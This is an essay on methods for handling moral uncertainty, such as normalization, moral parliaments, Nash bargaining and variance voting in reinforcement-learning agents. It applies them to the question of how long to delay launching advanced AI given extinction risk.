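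The proof applies only when the theories' numbers are already on a common scale, so it doesn't cover normalized ones. With two options, a narrow rule would follow utilitarianism and send the robot left. Szabo and colleagues say that such differences in magnitude can't simply be "normalised away", because real moral views do differ this much. They cite the ban on torture in international law, which allows no exceptions, even to prevent a catastrophe. This is a good reason to doubt that normalization shows how theories compare, but someone can accept that the differences are real and still want to limit their effect.

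Szabo and colleagues propose two other methods. One discards the most extreme evaluations of each option, up to a chosen share of credence at either end, before averaging. The other uses the credence-weighted median. Both have awkward results when there are only two theories. If the share is 10 per cent and the exchange rate is fixed, someone choosing between the three launch dates launches now at 10 per cent credence in totalism and waits 50 years at 11 per cent. With the median, she follows whichever view has more than half her credence, however much is at stake according to the other. Szabo and colleagues concede that this may seem a lot to accept in order to avoid fanaticism.

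### Tiny chances of a vast future

Normalization limits the influence of an improbable theory, but it doesn't change how much weight a theory gives to improbable outcomes. Suppose a person can fund one of two projects, neither of which affects anyone now alive. A safety programme would lower the probability of extinction in the year 2300 by 10 percentage points. With 70 trillion later lives at stake, that saves 7 trillion lives in expectation. A physics project has a one-in-a-billion chance of making the future a billion times larger and will otherwise achieve nothing, so its expected gain is 70 trillion lives.

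If totalism ranks options by expected total well-being, the physics project is ten times better. Normalization divides both options' values by the same number, so the project is still ten times better. The person-affecting view is indifferent between the options, so anyone unsure only between these two views should fund the physics project, even at 1 per cent credence in totalism and even though the funding will almost certainly achieve nothing.

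MacAskill and colleagues defend maximizing expected choice-worthiness by arguing that moral uncertainty should be treated like uncertainty about facts. But nobody deciding whether to wear a seatbelt first evens out the stakes between a crash and a safe journey. Someone who normalizes the stakes between moral theories, yet lets a one-in-a-billion chance count in full within totalism, needs to explain why the two kinds of uncertainty should be treated differently.

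Baker quotes a suggestion by MacAskill and colleagues that the best solution to fanaticism about facts will probably work for moral theories too. If so, normalization may not be necessary. Baker considers one such solution, converting choice-worthiness into a utility with an upper limit. If the limit is 100, an option worth 1,000,000 on a theory with 0.001 per cent credence counts for only 100 and no longer determines the choice. But options worth 100,000 and 10,000 on two different theories then count for almost exactly the same. Someone with 49 per cent credence in the theory with ten times more at stake and 51 per cent in the other has to follow the other, which seems wrong. Baker adds that someone unsure about morality should also be unsure whether this kind of caution is appropriate.

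### A moral parliament

Another remedy is to seek a compromise between theories without putting them on one scale. In *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (2021), Toby Newberry and Toby Ord imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The right choice is whatever this parliament would decide. They prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Delegates then have a reason to trade, because every vote raises an option's chance of winning, whereas under simple majority rule the delegates for a theory with 51 per cent credence could ignore everyone else.

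Nick Bostrom suggested a moral parliament in 2006, and he has described the person-affecting stance of his paper on superintelligence as a possible caucus in such a parliament. Suppose that caucus and a totalist one have equal numbers and must choose between the three launch dates. If each votes for its favourite, there is an even chance of launching now or waiting 50 years. Living people can then expect 771 more years of life on average, and the risk of extinction is 11 per cent. Both caucuses could do better by making a deal, and bargaining theory offers a way to predict which deal they would make.

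### Bargaining over the launch date

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) adapt the Nash bargaining solution to moral theories. The standard solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over a fallback, which is what happens without an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each theory's gain to the power of the credence in that theory before multiplying, and they allow lotteries as well as single options.

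In the launch-date example, no single date beats the even lottery on both views. Waiting 5 years has a 15 per cent risk of extinction, which is worse for the totalist caucus than the 11 per cent it gets without a deal. But a lottery between waiting 5 years and waiting 50 can satisfy both. Let *q* be the chance of the 5-year delay. With each view's values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the 5-year delay is worth 0.907 on the person-affecting view and 0.278 on totalism. The fallback is worth 0.5 on each. The product to maximize at equal credence is then

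(0.907*q* − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.722*q*),

leaving out the equal powers, which do not change the answer. The first bracket is zero at *q* = 0.551 and the second at *q* = 0.692. The product is highest halfway between them, at *q* = 0.622. The bargain is therefore a 62 per cent chance of waiting 5 years and a 38 per cent chance of waiting 50. Living people can expect 815 years and the risk falls to 10.1 per cent, so both caucuses gain.

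Options that nobody wants do not affect this bargain. Adding the option of never launching changed the recommendation under both range and variance normalization, but it leaves the bargain the same because it changes neither caucus's favourite. Normalization can match this by leaving out options that are worse on every theory, but that fix failed once a third theory with 1 per cent credence favoured never launching. Bargaining works much better with such a theory, because never launching gets a chance of about 1 per cent and the odds of the other two options barely change.

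A lottery is also unnecessary if any launch date within 50 years is an option. If risk falls steadily, as assumed earlier, the bargain is a delay of about 17 years. Range normalization gave the same answer, but only when the options did not include never launching.

### What the bargain depends on

The weak point is the choice of fallback, because theories don't really negotiate and so there is no actual outcome that would follow if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several fallbacks and find none clearly correct. The table applies some of them to the three launch dates, with equal credence in each theory.

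| Fallback | Launch now | Wait 5 years | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even lottery between the two favourites | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Each view gets its worst launch date | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| Launching now | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Never launching, worth 0 on totalism | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Never launching, worth 0.9 on totalism | 0% | 1% | 99% |

If developers will launch now unless there is an agreement, the person-affecting caucus already has what it wants and gives up nothing. That may describe the politics accurately, but it is no reason to think that launching now is right. Some fallbacks also reintroduce fanaticism. If the fallback is never launching, and that is almost as good as the 50-year delay by totalist standards, the bargain is almost certain to be the 50-year delay, even at 1 per cent credence in totalism, because the totalist caucus loses almost nothing by refusing anything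 else.

Bargaining is also insensitive to the stakes in simple choices. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if there are only two options, and the fallback is as bad for each theory as the option it ranks lower, the bargain is a lottery with odds equal to the credences. Someone with 51 per cent credence in totalism, choosing between launching now and waiting 50 years, would have a 51 per cent chance of waiting. The odds would be the same whether the wait cut the risk by 18 percentage points or by 0.1.

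Stakes count for more when several decisions go into one bargain. In an example from the same paper, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to help homeless people or to reduce extinction risk. She has equal credence in totalism, on which the donation decision matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing decision matters far more. If she bargains over each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected value is 0 on each theory. If she bargains over them together, she lets two die and donates to reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 out of 10 on each theory. The joint bargain is better on both theories, but nobody can bargain over all the decisions of a lifetime at once, and any smaller bundle seems arbitrary. Whether totalist delegates could trade influence over AI for influence over pandemics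 would depend on how someone had grouped the decisions.

Nash bargaining treats splitting a sum between two causes and tossing a coin for the whole sum as equally good if their expected values match. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that many donors who are unsure between two causes like to split their money, but few would be just as happy to toss a coin for all of it. Bostrom's original parliament avoids real lotteries. Its delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, but the option with the most votes wins. In the launch-date example, the totalist caucus would agree to a 62/38 lottery and then get a 5-year delay for certain, which is worse for it than no deal.

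Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choice-worthiness, mainly because its results depend on how one bundles decisions and because it is indifferent between compromises and lotteries. They think the best argument for bargaining is that it resists fanaticism better, but they leave open whether fanaticism is a fault. For AI delay, it seems at least as serious a problem that Bostrom, in his remark about a person-affecting caucus, doesn't specify the fallback if bargaining fails. Changing that fallback can move the outcome from launching now to waiting 50 years, even if credences stay the same.

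## Inconsistent choices over time

The pace of AI will depend on many decisions made over time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed that labs agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up. Under such a scheme, someone has to decide at each step whether to continue or wait. Similarly, a government that starts a pause will later have to extend it or end it. A rule for moral uncertainty could give a reasonable answer each time and still produce a bad sequence of decisions.

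### Cycles

When there are only two options, narrow rules always choose the one with more credence behind it. Their choices can therefore form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. An appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves this with an example.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
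| S | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose someone must choose between A and B, between B and C, and between C and A. Theories R and T prefer B to A, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Theories R and S prefer C to B, so C wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Theories S and T prefer A to C, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. She therefore chooses B over A, C over B and A over C.

The same can happen with launch dates. Bostrom warns that AI could advance explosively after a pause if hardware and algorithms keep improving during it, which would be riskier than steady progress. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent if AI is launched now, 22 per cent after a 5-year pause and 2 per cent after a 50-year pause. Suppose also that a third moral view requires the consent of most people alive, as Haggstrom does. A launch now would happen without a vote. A 5-year pause would leave time for one, and after a 50-year pause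 most of the voters would have died before the launch. The scores for this third view are invented.

| | Credence | Launch now | Wait 5 years | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view (expected life-years) | 40% | 1,120 | 968 | 422 |
| Totalism (chance of avoiding extinction) | 30% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Consent view | 30% | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Launching now beats waiting 5 years, waiting 5 years beats waiting 50, and waiting 50 years beats launching now. If a legislature follows a narrow rule and compares two dates at a time, keeping the winner each time, the result depends on which pair it compares first. It waits 50 years if it first compares launching now with waiting 5 years, launches now if it first compares waiting 5 years with waiting 50, and waits 5 years if it first compares launching now with waiting 50. Legislators who looked ahead would vote differently, but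 each order of votes would still lead to a different date.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count cycles as a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to reject narrow rules. A broad rule with a fixed scale avoids cycles as long as an option's value doesn't depend on what else is available, because each option then has a single score. Cycles of this kind also arise only with three or more theories. Someone unsure only between totalism and a person-affecting view normally gives one of them more than half her credence, and she follows that theory's ranking in every choice between two options.

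### A launch date that keeps moving

Narrow rules can also cause trouble when there are only two theories and nobody learns anything new. In the earlier example, the launch could take place in any year up to 50, and the risk fell steadily from 20 to 2 per cent. At equal credence, range normalization recommended waiting 17 years. Suppose the decision-maker applies the rule again in year 17 to the remaining dates.

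| Year in which she applies the rule | Risk if she launches then | Recommended further wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 17 years |
| 17 | 9.1% | 13 years |
| 30 | 5.0% | 9 years |
| 39 | 3.3% | 5 years |
| 44 | 2.6% | 3 years |

She doesn't launch before year 49. At the start, the last 7 percentage points of risk reduction took up 40 per cent of the totalist scale. By year 17 the earlier dates are no longer options, so those 7 points take up the whole scale, while the person-affecting scale has hardly changed. Variance normalization has the same fault, since it first recommends a delay of 19 years and then, when those have passed, another 13.

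If she could always wait up to 50 more years, and the risk kept falling at the same rate, she would choose to wait another 17 or 18 years every time she applied range normalization. She would never launch, even after the risk had fallen to a hundredth of a percentage point.

With a fixed exchange rate of 39 years of life per percentage point, as in the broad calculation, she launches in year 17 as planned, provided she still counts only the people who were alive at the start. If she is a presentist and counts whoever is alive at each decision, she launches in about year 11, because the children born while she waits also stand to gain from an early launch. This change of plan comes from presentism, not from the exchange rate.

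### Gustafsson's argument

Gustafsson defended following the most credible theory but later found an argument against doing so. The argument also applies to other rules that avoid comparing theories, including narrow variance normalization, and it works even with only two theories.

Suppose someone has equal credence in theories T1 and T2. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which one. Reading it will raise her credence in that theory by ε, which is less than 1/4. The diagram shows the choices she will face if ε is 0.1.

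```
The new argument
|
+-- favours T1 (probability 1/2)
|     credence: 60% in T1, 40% in T2
|       up:    5 on T1, 1 on T2
|       down:  4 on T1, 4 on T2
|
+-- favours T2 (probability 1/2)
      credence: 40% in T1, 60% in T2
        up:    1 on T1, 5 on T2
        down:  4 on T1, 4 on T2
```

Each choice has two options, so a narrow rule follows the more credible theory and she goes up in both cases. If T1 is true, her credences imply a 60 per cent probability that the argument favours T1, so going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always going down is worth 4. The calculation for T2 is the same. In general, going up is worth 3 + 4ε, which is below 4 whenever ε is below 1/4. She can work out before reading the paper that the rule will do worse in expectation than always going down, whichever theory is true.

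The options in that case oddly depend on which moral argument turns up, so Gustafsson gives another case in which chance determines the options independently of the arguments. This second case fits a pause in AI development quite well. Suppose a government has a ten-year pause in place, and events abroad will soon let it either end the pause early or extend it by decades, with equal probability.

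| | Person-affecting view | Totalism |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pause as planned | 6 | 6 |
| End it early | 7 | 1 |
| Extend it by decades | 1 | 7 |

Before then, a new argument will raise the government's credence in one of the views from 50 to 60 per cent. Under a narrow rule, it ends the pause if it can and the argument favoured the person-affecting view. It extends the pause if it can and the argument favoured totalism. Otherwise it keeps to the plan. If the person-affecting view is true, the expected value is

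0.6 × (½ × 7 + ½ × 6) + 0.4 × (½ × 6 + ½ × 1) = 5.3,

and by symmetry it is also 5.3 if totalism is true. Keeping the pause whatever happens is worth 6 on both views.

The government could avoid the loss by adopting the best plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring moral evidence that arrives later, and that the starting point has no special authority. Those are good objections to a general policy of never reconsidering. But a government can also bind itself by treaty, and in this example both views favour a treaty that keeps the pause.

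### Whether the argument reaches broad rules

A broad rule with a fixed measure escapes this argument. Let *k* be its exchange rate between the two theories. At each choice, the rule picks the option with the highest value of

(current credence in T1) × (value on T1) + *k* × (current credence in T2) × (value on T2).

If she updates her credences in the standard way, we can multiply each choice by the probability of reaching it and add them up. Her whole plan then has the highest value of

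(initial credence in T1) × (expected value if T1 is true) + *k* × (initial credence in T2) × (expected value if T2 is true).

No plan can be better on both theories, because such a plan would have a higher total. In the pause example, the government ends the pause early only if *k*, the weight of a totalist unit relative to a person-affecting one, is below 0.3. It extends the pause only if *k* is above 3.3, so no constant *k* allows both.

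Gustafsson accepts that maximizing expected moral value has this advantage as long as the exchange rate stays the same. He objects to how broad variance normalization sets that rate. If the measure follows an agent's current credences about which options she will have, he thinks the problems of narrow rules return. If it follows a fundamental prior, what she should do today depends on beliefs she held before she had any evidence, which he finds implausible. He also cites the economist Marcus Pivato's complaint that MacAskill and colleagues never justify their weights.

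He concludes that maximizing expected moral value might still be the best approach even if the exchange rate is arbitrary, because a constant rate keeps choices consistent. This reasoning supports broad rules over narrow ones, but not variance normalization in particular. The content-based rate, at which a percentage point of extinction risk is worth 8,750 years of life per person, would keep choices just as consistent as the rate of 39 years.

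### When the measure changes

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that a measure based on an agent's current credences can lead her to make choices she knows she will regret. Starting a pause could be such a choice.

Suppose a government has equal credence in totalism and a person-affecting view, and its measure makes a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk worth 39 years of life per person. It can start a ten-year pause, which leaves the risk at 20 per cent until the last year and then lowers it to 10 per cent. On Bostrom's formula, the average living person loses 130 expected years from the pause. The ten-point reduction in risk is worth 390 years per person, so the government starts the pause.

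The government sets up a safety agency to run the pause, a step it had thought very unlikely. The agency brings it many more decisions about extinction risk, most of them with ordinary stakes for people now alive. The government now expects such decisions to make up 1 in 100 of those it faces, up from 1 in 10,000. This makes the typical totalist stake ten times larger, so a percentage point of risk is worth only 3.9 years. After one year, finishing the pause would mean losing 106 years per person for a gain now worth 39, so the government launches the AI. Living people have lost about 27 expected years each and the risk is still 20 per cent, so both views rank this outcome below never having started the pause.

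A government that foresaw this would not start the pause, even though on its current scale the full pause's benefit is three times the loss it causes. Not every change of plan is a fault. Even with a fixed scale, a government can have reason to change course if a safety test goes badly or a good argument lowers its credence in totalism.

A fundamental prior prevents the reversal by keeping the value of a percentage point at 39 years. But that prior is hard to state, and a pause lasting decades would span many governments, whose priors might differ. If one government's prior implies 39 years per percentage point and the next one's implies 3.9, the second will abandon the pause, as in the example. To be consistent over time, governments would have to adopt a common exchange rate, perhaps in law, but they wouldn't need to derive it from anyone's prior.

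### Variance voting in artificial agents

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman had to decide what to normalize over time when they built agents that follow several moral theories. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, first posted in 2020, they trained small neural networks on trolley problems in a grid world. Each action affected which situations the agent would face later, so they couldn't score actions by their immediate results alone.

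For each theory *i*, they estimated *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total choice-worthiness to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following the agent's actual policy. They calculated the variance of these values across the *k* actions in each situation, and averaged it over the situations the agent meets:

σ² = average over *s* of (1/*k*) Σ (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − mean of *Q* in *s*)²

The agent divides each theory's values by their standard deviation, σ, before combining them. Because σ reflects only the situations the agent encounters, it depends on the agent's own behaviour.

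In one test, the agent could do nothing, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or push a large man in front of it. Utilitarianism favoured pushing, and a rule-based theory favoured doing nothing. Under variance voting, the agent compromised by switching the trolley when its credences in the two theories were fairly close. Under Nash voting, it almost never did, partly because of tactical voting.

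In another test, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. Lying without pushing breaks a rule and saves nobody, so neither theory ranks it above doing nothing. When Ecoffet and Lehman used standard Q-learning, which in effect assumes that each theory will control every later step, the agent often lied and then failed to push. Utilitarianism's vote favored the lie because its value estimate assumed a push, which the other theory's vote then blocked. Estimating values from the agent's actual policy nearly eliminated this problem. The result suggests that combining theories over time requires a realistic forecast of one's later choices as well as a common scale.

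In the "doomsday" test, the extra option was worth −300 under utilitarianism, compared with −1 for switching and minus the number of people on the track for doing nothing. Under the rule-based theory, doomsday was worth −10, switching −1 and doing nothing 0. In a simplified calculation that treats the dilemma as a single choice and averages over one to ten people on the track, the agent needs 37 per cent credence in utilitarianism to switch and save ten people without the doomsday option, and 78 per cent with it. The extra option did not affect Nash voting.

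Ecoffet and Lehman also constructed a case in which variance voting never settles. Two theories with equal credence disagree about the first step, and each has the same amount at stake in it. Whichever path the agent takes, the theory that favoured it has more at stake in the next choice. That theory's average variance is then 1,300, against 1,252 for the other, so its vote on the first step counts for slightly less and the agent changes to the other path. The theories' roles are then reversed, so the agent changes back. This is the simplest form of reversal from a changing measure, since the agent's own choices alter the scale. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that an agent could settle by taking each path half the time, but they did not test this.

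Random choice has its own problem when decisions repeat, because an agent that draws a theory at every step will eventually act on one with tiny credence. Suppose a government held such a lottery every year, and a theory with 1 per cent credence favoured an immediate launch. The chance of drawing that theory at least once in 50 years would be about 40 per cent.

These experiments were small, with one training run per variant and credences that the designers fixed in advance. Later work has mostly addressed different questions. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) considers agents with a separate reward function for each ethical value. It finds that this design fits moral categories better than a single reward does, but notes that the relative importance of values, such as keeping a promise and saving a child, can change between situations.

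Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let credences change with the action under consideration, because a robot may predict the results of some actions better than others. In their example, a robot must choose between two burning rooms. One form of utilitarianism scores the left room at 1 and the right at 0, and another scores them at 4 and 3. The robot's credences in the two theories are 60 and 40 per cent for the left room but 13 and 87 per cent for the right. The left room's expected score is therefore 2.2 and the right room's is 2.61, so the robot goes right although both theories favour the left.

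Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and say it shows the limits of methods that ignore context. A simpler diagnosis is that credence in a moral theory shouldn't differ between two options in the same choice. If the robot's predictions are unreliable, it can represent that as uncertainty about what will happen. If it used the same credences in the moral theories for both options, whatever they were, it would go left.
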